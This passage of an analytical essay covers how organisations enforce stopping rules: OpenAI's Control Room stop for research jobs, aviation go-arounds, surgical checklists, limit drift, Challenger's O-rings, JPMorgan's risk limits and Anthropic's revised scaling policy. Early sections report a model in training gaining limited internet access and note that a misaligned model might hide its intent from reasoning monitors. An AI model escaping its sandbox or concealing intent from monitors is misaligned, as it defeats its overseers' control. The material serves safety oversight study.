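The layers are not fully independent either. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's example that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. A model whose alignment has failed might also reveal less in its reasoning, which would weaken both the alignment and monitoring layers.

Isolation also blocks some useful work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex blocks network access by default, which prevents a program from uploading private files but also from downloading software it legitimately needs. Users can widen the permissions but the model cannot, so the strength of the limit depends on how readily people grant access.

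OpenAI has added a central stop for research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an identification number, which the computers producing a model's output use to check with a service called Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. Researchers often rewrite their own programs, so the company put the stop in the shared system that runs the models, where it does not depend on each program's code.

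According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output also stops if the service breaks down. This "fail-closed" design suits research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time, but it would be bad for an aircraft's controls. If the service breaks down often, though, researchers under pressure will want a way to work without it, and 18 days a year of exceptions would weaken this stop as they weakened the interlock.

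The 35 seconds Control Room needs are also only the last part of the delay. On 20 September, before Control Room was in place, monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had gained limited internet access. A person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job went on for about two and a half hours. A model taking one action a second would take 35 actions in 35 seconds, 900 in 15 minutes and 9,000 in two and a half hours. A faster stop helps most when the monitor is quick and can trigger the stop without waiting for a person.

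OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for developers to justify their safeguards in structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the stop works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has stopped a job or how many stops followed false alerts. Those figures, along with the number of hours any job ran outside the system, would let an outsider make the same calculation for Control Room that a plant manager can make for an interlock.

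## Getting people to stop when a rule says stop

Control Room can end a model's output without anyone's consent. Many other limits work only if a person notices that the rule applies, interrupts the job and accepts the delay. Airline landings are a good case for studying how often people do this, because the rule is clear, pilots train for it and the aircraft records what they did.

### The landing rule

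In a *stabilised approach*, the aircraft is on the right path to the runway, at the right speed, rate of descent and engine power, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines choose a height, called a gate, by which the approach must be stabilised. If it isn't, or if it becomes unstable below the gate, the pilots must *go around*, which means adding power, climbing away and usually trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, long recommended a gate of 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. At a normal descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft passes 1,000 feet about 86 seconds before it lands.

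Pilots rarely follow the rule to abandon an unstable approach and go around. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that pilots went around on only about 3 per cent of those. At those rates, an airline that makes 100,000 approaches a year would have up to 4,000 unstable ones and go around on about 120. About 65 per cent of all accidents happen during approach and landing, and according to one analysis, going around would have prevented more than 80 per cent of these. Blajev and Curtis therefore thought that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, though they called the underlying studies somewhat subjective.

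To find out why pilots land from unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously online. Some had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly told each of these pilots which kind of event to recall, so that the two groups would be similar. Pilots who recalled going around rated how risky or unmanageable the instability was at an average of 4.2 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those who recalled landing. The groups were equally tired and equally confident that they could fly a go-around. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots describing a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 per cent of those describing a landing.

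Random assignment made the groups of pilots comparable, but their flights still differed. Water, snow or ice on the runway was a factor in 12 per cent of the go-arounds and 6 per cent of the landings, so part of the difference in perceived danger reflected a real difference in danger. The events were also about three years old on average, and the pilots knew the outcomes.

Only 4 to 7 per cent of pilots said that their company reprimanded people for going around, but fewer than half of those who recalled landing instead expected a reprimand for that. In an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis said that pilots who ignored the policy got "no feedback one way or the other".

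Their managers often did not know what was happening. In a separate survey of 128 managers, only 32 per cent claimed to know how often the industry's pilots complied. Those who offered a figure guessed 20 per cent on average for the industry and 34 per cent for their own companies. Most managers who opened the survey never finished it, and Blajev and Curtis suspected that those who did were more concerned about the problem than the rest. Many airlines had also programmed their flight-data systems to report an approach only if it broke more than one criterion. The policy required a go-around for breaking even one, so a pilot could continue approaches that broke a single criterion for years without a manager hearing of it.

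### Moving the limit closer to danger

Pilots told the researchers that the criteria were unrealistic. They thought they could correct their speed and rate of descent down to about 500 feet. They had some reason to doubt the higher gate, because the foundation's guidance allowed aircraft circling to land to line up with the runway as low as 300 feet.

Like a padded limit in a factory, a gate set too far from danger can lose its credibility, and pilots may then ignore it even on the days when it matters. Going around also has risks of its own. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed three gates:

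| Height | What the crew should have achieved | If they have not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Flaps and wheels selected for landing | Continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | A fully stable approach | Continue only if it can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet and below | A stable approach all the way down | Go around without hesitation |

The lowest gate is based on the worst case considered, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. Certification rules allow the engines eight seconds to produce enough power to climb. The aircraft would lose 200 feet in that time, leaving a margin of 100 feet.

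An example with invented numbers shows what the change could achieve. Suppose an industry has 100,000 unstable approaches. If the crew lands, 95,000 of them have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in an accident, and the other 5,000 have a 1 in 1,000 chance. A go-around has a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending in one. The industry can expect about six accidents if every crew lands, five if every crew goes around, and 1.2 if only the crews on the 5,000 dangerous approaches go around. A more selective rule is much safer, then, if it picks out the right approaches. If crews land from four-fifths of the dangerous ones, the expected number rises back to five.

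The main objection is that lowering the gate rewards pilots for ignoring it. Those who learned to disregard 1,000 feet may also disregard 300 feet, about 26 seconds from the ground. Rasmussen's findings on drivers suggest that crews might use the extra room to start slowing down later. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warns in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that a lower gate in clear weather may simply produce more rushed approaches, with less time for the go-around. A couple of airlines also reported privately to the 2017 project that their compliance was close to 100 per cent. If they were right, pilots can follow a strict rule when the company manages it properly.

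Compliance figures can't settle this, because they depend on the definition of an unstable approach. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European programme that pools airlines' data, counts an approach as unstable if it breaks three criteria between 1,000 and 500 feet, or one below 500. Suppose an airline has 100 approaches that break a single criterion above 500 feet and then recover, and 20 that are unstable below 500 feet. Its pilots go around on five of the 20. Compliance is 4 per cent if the airline counts all 120 approaches as unstable, and 25 per cent under the European definition.

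An airline that moves its gate should therefore judge the change by how many hard landings, tail strikes and runway overruns it has, and how many of its aircraft are still unstable below 300 feet. The foundation's reviewers sensibly asked for a trial of the new gates in normal operations before the foundation adopted them.

There is little sign that pilots have become more willing to go around since 2017. In August 2026 the Civil Aviation Authority reported that more crews were continuing unstable approaches to a landing, but it did not give the share that went around. AIN's *Go-arounds are normal and expected outcome* (2026), a commentary on that notice, repeated an American figure of 3 to 5 per cent for that share without dating it. The regulator's data for 2024 and 2025 suggest that a mishap is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. Most of the mishaps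 were hard landings, landings too far down the runway or tail strikes. The ratio probably overstates the benefit of going around, since a gusty wind can cause both an unstable approach and a hard landing.

Estimates of how often unstable approaches contribute to accidents also vary widely. The regulator cites an older figure of 66 per cent of approach and landing accidents, while IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association, gives 26 per cent for 2016 to 2020.

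### Two views of rules

The dispute over the gates reflects a wider disagreement about what rules are for. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two views. One view is that experts should write rules in advance to limit workers' choices, and managers should suppress violations. The other is that skilled workers create and adapt rules to handle situations the experts did not foresee, and that knowing how to adapt them is much of the workers' competence.

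Much of the support for the second view comes from field research. Rasmussen cited studies in which nuclear operators, whose work is unusually tightly controlled, repeatedly modified their instructions in ways that looked quite rational given their workload and the time they had. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, studied road maintenance crews and distinguished two problems that managers might both call rule-breaking. In some work, even best practice could not remove a major source of risk, while in other work the crews knew what could happen but underestimated the danger. Stricter enforcement does nothing about the first problem, because a crew that follows every rule is still in danger.

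The landing survey supports the first view in one respect, as it suggests that a rule made in advance can protect people from judgements they would later distrust. Pilots who landed from an unstable approach used their judgement, as the second view recommends, but many regretted it. Asked on a six-point scale how far they agreed that they should not have made the decision they did, they averaged 4.2, compared with 1.4 for pilots who went around.

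A fixed rule makes most sense when harm is rare, severe and quick, because workers can't learn from experience where the danger begins and have no time to work it out. It also helps when strangers need to predict one another's actions, as pilots and air traffic controllers do. Workers' own judgment suits varied work where mistakes show quickly and do little harm, such as deciding which pothole to repair first. The same road crew may still need a fixed rule about closing the lane to traffic.

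One job can use both approaches at different times. Hale and Borys propose a system for managing rules that centres on monitoring and adapting them. An airline could require crews to go around at the gate without debate, then use their reports to reconsider the gate every six months. Blajev and Curtis would also allow some choice before the flight reaches the critical point. For example, if a company requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, the crew might agree during the briefing to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway. They would decide while they still had time to think, under conditions the company had set.

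### Checklists and the power to halt a procedure

Surgeons also find it hard to stop work that seems to be going well. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes the team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. During these pauses they confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a trial published in 2009, hospitals in rich and poor countries recorded fewer deaths and complications after they introduced the checklist. A 2014 study in Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly on their use of the checklist, found no significant effect.

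Both results may be accurate. The 2009 trial compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, so other improvements made at the time could have contributed. Those hospitals had also volunteered and had help introducing it. In Ontario, hospitals reported that their teams nearly always used the checklist, but some teams may have completed the form without stopping to listen.

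Suppose that 5 per cent of operations lead to complications and that a proper pause prevents 30 per cent of those complications. If every team ticks the boxes but only one in five really pauses, the hospital's records will show perfect compliance, while the complication rate will fall only to 4.7 per cent. To have a four in five chance of detecting such a small fall, researchers would need about 80,000 operations from before the pause was introduced and as many from afterwards.

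A programme in Michigan's intensive care units let nurses halt the insertion of a *central line* if the doctor skipped a step on a checklist, unless it was an emergency. A central line is a tube placed in a large vein, and it can let bacteria into the blood. Doctors had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic, use full sterile coverings, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines that the patient no longer needed.

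Infections fell sharply, but nobody can say how much of the fall came from the nurses' authority, because the programme also gave the units regular reports of their infection rates, made other changes, and had no separate control group. Still, the arrangement dealt with a weakness of the surgical checklist by having a second person watch for each step, with permission to act if the doctor missed one.

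### What makes a stop likely

Aviation and medicine suggest four conditions that make people more likely to stop. The first is a clear trigger. A rule that gives a height and a speed is clearer than "go around if the approach feels unsafe," which makes the pilot weigh the danger while busy flying. Under the 2017 proposal, the pilot monitoring the instruments would announce the aircraft's state at every gate on every approach. At present, that pilot may stay silent because all is well, because they missed the problem, or because they are junior and afraid to correct the captain. Blajev and Curtis thought that automatic alerts might improve decisions more than anything else, partly because alerts don't depend on a junior pilot speaking up.

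The second condition is a named person with authority to stop the work. Many construction and oil companies tell all their workers that they may stop an unsafe job. This is useful when only one worker can see the danger, but if ten people can see it, each may wait for someone more senior to speak. It is better to give one person the duty to stop the job and still allow everyone else to stop it. The Civil Aviation Authority leaves the final decision with the captain, who needs no reason to go around but is expected to continue an unstable approach only if a specific hazard would make going around more dangerous.

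People also must not be penalized for stops that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose an AI developer finds that one in 50 alerts about its training runs is genuine. Each stop costs $100,000 in lost computing time, and stopping a genuine escape prevents $20 million of harm on average. Stopping for all 50 alerts costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of harm, so the rule is worth having. But an engineer whose manager judges each stop by its result will look wrong 49 times out of 50 and soon start waiting for more evidence. The manager should instead judge whether the alert met the trigger, and treat needless stops as part of the rule's cost. People who report someone else for failing to stop also need protection.

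Finally, people need to have rehearsed what they will do when a rule says stop. Pilots may hesitate to go around if they have practised it only from the standard height with everything prepared. The Civil Aviation Authority wants them to practise it close to the ground, at speeds that are too high or too low, and with the flaps in different positions. An AI developer could similarly have the engineer on call halt a real training run at three in the morning, save the records and hand over to the security team. The first drill might reveal practical problems, such as the engineer's account lacking permission to stop the run.

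### Finding out why people do not stop

People fail to stop for different reasons, and a remedy for one may make another worse. A manager can begin by checking four possibilities:

| Reason | How to check | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: they do not know the rule, or do not realise that it applies now | Ask them to state the limit and the required action, then test them in a realistic exercise | Training, a better display or an alert |
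| Impossibility: they cannot follow the rule and do the job | Have an experienced worker try to follow it through a normal shift | More time, staff or equipment, or a different rule |
| Disagreement: they think the limit is wrong | Ask anonymously where they would put it and compare their answers with records of harm | An explanation of the limit, or a new limit |
| Gain: they benefit from continuing | Compare how often they stop when it is cheap and when it is expensive | Removing the reward for continuing, and penalties for deliberate breaches |

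It makes sense to check first whether people can follow the rule. If a nurse has 12 minutes to do 20 minutes of checks and is threatened with punishment, she will complete the forms without doing any extra checks. The manager will then find it harder to discover the problem, because the records will look better.

The landing survey suggests how this might work for an airline. Pilots disagreed with some of the criteria, but their average agreement with company policy was 4.2 to 4.8 out of 6, so few can have rejected the rule altogether. On a four-point scale, they rated the influence of commercial pressure to land at only 1.3 to 1.6 on average, though people may not notice such pressure or want to admit it. The largest differences were in how dangerous the approach had seemed and whether anyone in the cockpit had suggested going around. An airline with similar results should probably start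 with alerts, spoken calls at the gates and a conversation after every unstable landing, and keep measuring afterwards because compliance can fade over the years. If pilots still land when the alert sounds, and do so more often when the flight is late, the airline has good evidence that the gain from landing is part of the problem.

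## Exceptions, revisions and the erosion of limits

A limit can weaken even if nobody decides to abandon it. Suppose a tank has a limit of 90°C. Operators may let it reach 92°C on busy days until that seems normal, a process called *drift*. A manager may sign a *waiver*, formal permission to run the tank at 92°C for one week, and then sign another every week for a year. Or the company may raise the limit to 95°C.

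The tank gets hotter in every case, but the company's records differ. Somebody has to compare the readings with the limit to find drift. Waivers leave signed permissions that an auditor can count. A rewritten limit is the easiest to miss, because a reading of 92 now complies with it.

### Drift on an anaesthesia ward

In 2004 the chief anaesthetist at Percy, a French military teaching hospital, introduced a new protocol. The day before an operation, the anaesthetist who visited the patient had to write down which drugs would put the patient to sleep, how the team would keep the patient asleep, and how it would keep the airway open. The plan had to be written down because a different anaesthetist might be on duty the next day. All the staff signed the protocol.

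Two anaesthetists on the ward then secretly checked whether their colleagues followed the rule. They examined the records of 717 patients who had a general anaesthetic during four periods of two or three weeks. Before the rule, doctors recorded an average of 62 per cent of the required items. They recorded 78 per cent just after its introduction and about the same six months later. By twelve months the figure had fallen sharply, and for the drugs that put patients to sleep it was almost back to its original level.

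The chief anaesthetist had neither withdrawn the rule nor mentioned it in official briefings, and doctors received no feedback on whether they followed it. They followed it more often for the first operation of the day, usually the most complex, and less often for unscheduled surgery. After a year they also followed it less often for Monday operations. On Sundays a single anaesthetist had to visit all of Monday's patients and handle emergencies. One Sunday an anaesthetist refused to come back for a patient who had arrived late and was not critically ill, and the discussion afterwards convinced staff that the rule was not absolutely necessary.

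The investigators also looked at four doctors individually. One rarely followed the rule and later admitted he had not seen what it added. Another followed it throughout. The other two complied for at least six months and then lapsed. The investigators suspected that one senior doctor's lapse had encouraged others to lapse, but they had too few doctors to separate his influence from the pressure of work.

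The study covered one ward with no comparison group, and the investigators found no adverse event related to the rule, so the doctors may have stopped following a rule that did little for patients. Deliberate departures from procedure are common, and Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, argue that they may outnumber errors in very safe systems because those systems have more rules to break. Most have limited consequences, so colleagues tolerate them. The Percy investigators feared that this tolerance would spread from minor rules to essential ones, and advised against introducing a rule that staff do not regard as a priority.

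### How a shrinking margin changes the odds

Drift is more dangerous when it uses up the margin before a safety boundary. Suppose a plant runs an average of 10 units from the boundary, and its readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall within 2 units of the average. If small changes in working practice reduce the margin by 5 per cent each quarter, after twelve quarters it will be 10 × 0.95¹² = 5.4 units.

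| Time | Margin | Chance that one reading crosses the boundary | Average wait for a crossing, at one reading a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 3 in 10 million | 9,500 years |
| After 1 year | 8.1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 120 years |
| After 2 years | 6.6 | 4.5 in 10,000 | 6 years |
| After 3 years | 5.4 | 3.5 in 1,000 | Under 10 months |

The margin between the average reading and the boundary has fallen by a little under half, from 5 standard deviations to 2.7. A crossing has become about 12,000 times more likely, because the tail of a normal curve thins very quickly. A real plant's readings may not follow a normal curve that far from the average, which would change the figures, but the risk would still usually grow much faster than the margin shrank.

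If the readings are independent, the plant has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all three years without a crossing, so its managers may have a perfect record. Even if the drift then stopped, the chance of at least one crossing in the fourth year would be about 70 per cent.

A manager who compares each quarter only with the one before could miss this drift. The average moves by at most half a unit between quarters, and the difference between two quarterly averages varies by about 0.3 by chance, so the manager could mistake the change for noise. After a year, however, the average is 1.9 units from where it began, about six times the typical chance difference. The plant should therefore keep its first quarter's average as a fixed reference, for the same reason that an AI developer needs a fixed baseline for marginal risk.

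### Waivers and the Challenger O-rings

Each waiver is recorded as an exception, but a long series of waivers can make the exception feel normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People see a result that is a warning by their own standards, find a reason to accept it once, and then judge the next result against the one they accepted.

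The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and at each joint a pair of rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. The design made no allowance for gas damage to the rings. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. After studying the damage, they concluded that the joint would still seal, and the flights continued. In 1982 NASA recognised that the second ring in a joint might not work if the first failed, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle, and it then waived its requirement for a backup.

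Erosion of the rings returned in 1984 and became common in 1985. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through one ring and damaged the ring behind it. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved, but repeatedly waived it to let flights go ahead.

Vaughan found much the same sequence each time. Signs of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged them and reviewed the evidence, and managers accepted the risk and launched. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, so accepting the danger did not look like misconduct to them. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

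Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to how managers had described their safety margin. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the joint was designed to have no erosion, so any erosion showed that it was not working as intended. Nobody understood what controlled the depth of the erosion, and it could easily be three times deeper on the next flight.

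On 27 January 1986, the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The forecast was below freezing. After NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and withdrew it. The engineers later told the commission investigating the accident that they had usually had to show that a launch was safe, but this time NASA wanted them to prove that it was unsafe. They could not, because nobody had flown in such cold. A booster joint failed, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

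Looking at the flights one at a time had also hidden the effect of temperature. The commission found damaged rings on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder. During the discussion before the launch, Thiokol and NASA compared only the flights with damage, which made the effect hard to see. The shuttle's record of success was also weak evidence of safety. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have more than a one in three chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

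Vaughan's explanation is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because engineers on any complex project find many unexpected results and correctly accept most of them. A practical test is whether they can explain an anomaly well enough to predict how bad it will be next time. Thiokol's engineers could not do this for the O-ring damage, so each successful flight showed only that the damage had not yet been severe enough to cause an accident.

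### How JPMorgan's limits gave way

Banks limit how much their traders may risk. In early 2012, JPMorgan's limits weakened in all three ways within four months. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of derivatives whose value depended on the creditworthiness of companies. In 2013 a US Senate subcommittee published a detailed account of how the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

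One of the limits was on *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In mid-January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank past its limit of $125 million. Senior executives approved a temporary increase to $140 million until the end of the month. On 30 January, just before the increase expired, a new model for calculating value at risk came into use. It cut the estimate for the office from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio was no safer.

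The office was now well within its limit, so its traders could take larger positions. The face value of the portfolio rose from $51 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter. The traders also ignored other measures of risk. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels between January and April, and by April the portfolio had exceeded one limit by more than 1,000 per cent. Staff recorded and reported the breaches, but for months nobody made the traders reduce their positions.

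An analyst in the same office had developed the new model, which required people to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate went from 4 to 6, the correct result was 2 divided by 5, or 0.4, but the spreadsheet gave 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. This made the market look half as volatile as it was. In May the bank went back to its old model and nearly doubled its published estimate for the first quarter.

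JPMorgan may have had a good reason to change the model, since the old one might have overstated the risk. But a company that changes how it measures risk also has to reconsider the limit. If a new thermometer reads half as high as the old one in the same tank, the limit has to come down by half, unless somebody can show that the old thermometer was wrong. The bank could have run both models for several months and kept the higher risk estimate within the limit while independent staff worked out why the models disagreed.

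### What a sound exception requires

Some exceptions make people safer. Suppose a reactor's owner has 72 hours to repair an emergency pump and finds the job will take 80. Without permission to keep the reactor running past the deadline, operators have to shut it down, and a shutdown has its own risks.

In the earlier example of a reactor with two pumps, the chance of an accident with no working pump was about 1 in 100,000 a year while one pump was under repair. Eight more hours at that rate add a risk of about 1 in 110 million. If a shutdown had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an accident, continuing to run for those eight hours would be about eleven times safer than shutting down. The two risks would be equal after roughly 88 hours of extra repair time, so the exception should expire by then, because shutting down would be safer after that.

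In cases like this, the NRC can agree not to enforce a technical specification for a short, stated period. It used to call this a temporary waiver of compliance and now calls it a notice of enforcement discretion. The owner may ask by telephone if time is short, but must follow up in writing. The owner must identify the requirement, explain why it can't comply, propose interim precautions, and show that continuing would not increase the overall radiological risk. An owner that wants a lasting change has to apply to amend its licence.

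Operators in an emergency may have no time to ask for permission. American rules let them depart from a technical specification if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would do so. A licensed senior operator must first approve the departure. This exception prevents the limit from causing a disaster without giving operators a general power to ignore it.

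Airlines decide many exceptions in advance. A *minimum equipment list* sets out which items may be broken when an aircraft takes off, under what conditions and for how long. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and an airline's own list may be stricter but not more lenient. In the United States, most items must be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 days, and the rest have their own time limits. If a cabin light fails just before departure, the crew can look up a decision that experts made without the pressure of waiting passengers, though the captain may still refuse to fly.

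A list of this kind can't cover every way that faults might interact. At Madrid in August 2008, a mechanic disconnected a faulty heater on a Spanair jet, as the list allowed. Investigators thought the fault that had left the heater on might also have silenced the warning that the flaps were not set for take-off, though they could not confirm it. The crew took off without flaps and the aircraft crashed, killing 154 people. Whoever approves an exception for a broken part should first ask why it broke.

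These arrangements share four features that also suit other industries. Somebody writes down the reason for the exception, the exception expires on a fixed date, a person who does not gain from it approves it, and whoever wants to proceed has to show that doing so is safe.

The expiry date matters partly because open exceptions pile up quickly. If a company grants 20 exceptions a month and each ends after a month, about 20 are in force at any time. If they have no end date and staff close 5 per cent of them each month, the number will climb towards 400, and nobody can then work out how they affect one another. An expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic, so each renewal should need a fresh argument, and the company should count how often it has renewed each exception.

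The burden of proof can reverse even where the written rules are good. In 2001 the NRC suspected that nozzles in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were cracking. Its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, but the owner wanted to wait for a planned refuelling, and the two sides settled on February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect required absolute proof of a problem before it would order a shutdown, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand to prove the danger 15 years earlier.

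### Anthropic's rewritten framework

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, the versions before 2026 committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The last of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), also covered models still in training. If one became at least as capable as a model that required a higher security standard, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would "pause training" until it was.

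Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, developers of the most capable models should make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported this as the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause, and quoted a board member who wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

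| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures; otherwise withdraw the model or delete it, and pause training of equally capable ones | No general duty to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Same duties | Delay a highly capable model until there is a strong case that risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Same duties | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
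| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements if the rival's actions pose a serious risk to the world | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must explain how rivals affected its decision if it relies on them |
| Changing the policy | Board approves after consulting an outside trust | The same |

Anthropic therefore still has a duty to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, or "strong evidence" that every rival with one can make a strong safety case. Companies keep much of this information secret, and when the evidence is unclear there is no duty to delay. The second condition is also hard to meet because it applies to every rival with such a model. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all four could do so would be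 only 41 per cent.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Version 3.0 still requires the company to publish regular risk reports explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks, but a weak explanation does not automatically stop anything.

The old policy was less strict than the word "pledge" suggests. A footnote in Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025, on condition that it announced the change and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Version 3.0 tightened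 Anthropic's procedure in one respect, by requiring both its board and the trust to approve the risk report if the risk from rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

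It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is stronger when rivals already sell equally dangerous models, because a pause by one developer then removes little risk. A pause may remove a great deal of risk if the developer is ahead, which is presumably why Anthropic kept the duty to delay in that case.

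In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promises, and that some no longer believe any AI developer's safety commitments. Many of them expect Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, as long as it does not interfere much with business. Anthropic did pause some of its work later in 2026, so it is still willing to stop in some circumstances. But outsiders need a promise to pause mainly for times when the company would rather not stop, and they can't rely much on a promise that the company can remove as such a time approaches.

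The timing supports part of this criticism. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The threshold in Version 3.0 is the ability to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is much further away. A separate threshold covers models with the opportunity for serious sabotage, and requires the company to publish an assessment of the risk. The rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks to prepare, so the dates alone don't show that the company moved the limit because a model was close to it.

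An earlier revision had followed a missed deadline more directly. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The same version removed a sixfold margin in the scale of training, which the company's tests in one area had not been designed to establish. Anthropic explained that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both explanations are plausible, and both changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

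Revisions since February have both strengthened and weakened the policy. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, includes a statement that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It also requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports, where previously everyone with regular clearance had to receive them. By then Anthropic had redefined its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. Under the July wording, a model that greatly sped up research would not cross the research threshold if other factors slowed AI progress enough to keep its overall pace steady.

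Anthropic publishes each version and a log of the changes, which is more than JPMorgan's traders did and lets outsiders make this comparison. Its exception has a written basis but no end date, and the company's own board approved it. Anthropic could have suspended its duty to pause and had the duty return automatically after a year unless the trust agreed to renew the suspension. The company would then have had to show regularly that its rivals' behaviour still justified the suspension.

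## What AI developers did when they reached their own limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026. In one case, a model had come close to a threshold in the company's framework. More often, a company stopped because something had gone wrong, or because it thought the risk was too high even though no written rule required it to stop. Stops that follow a written threshold are more useful to outsiders, who can read the rule in advance and object if the company ignores it.

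In every case the company itself decided when to stop and when to go on, so the table has no column for who decided.

| Case | Limit written beforehand? | Who noticed? | What stopped? | Condition for going on | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
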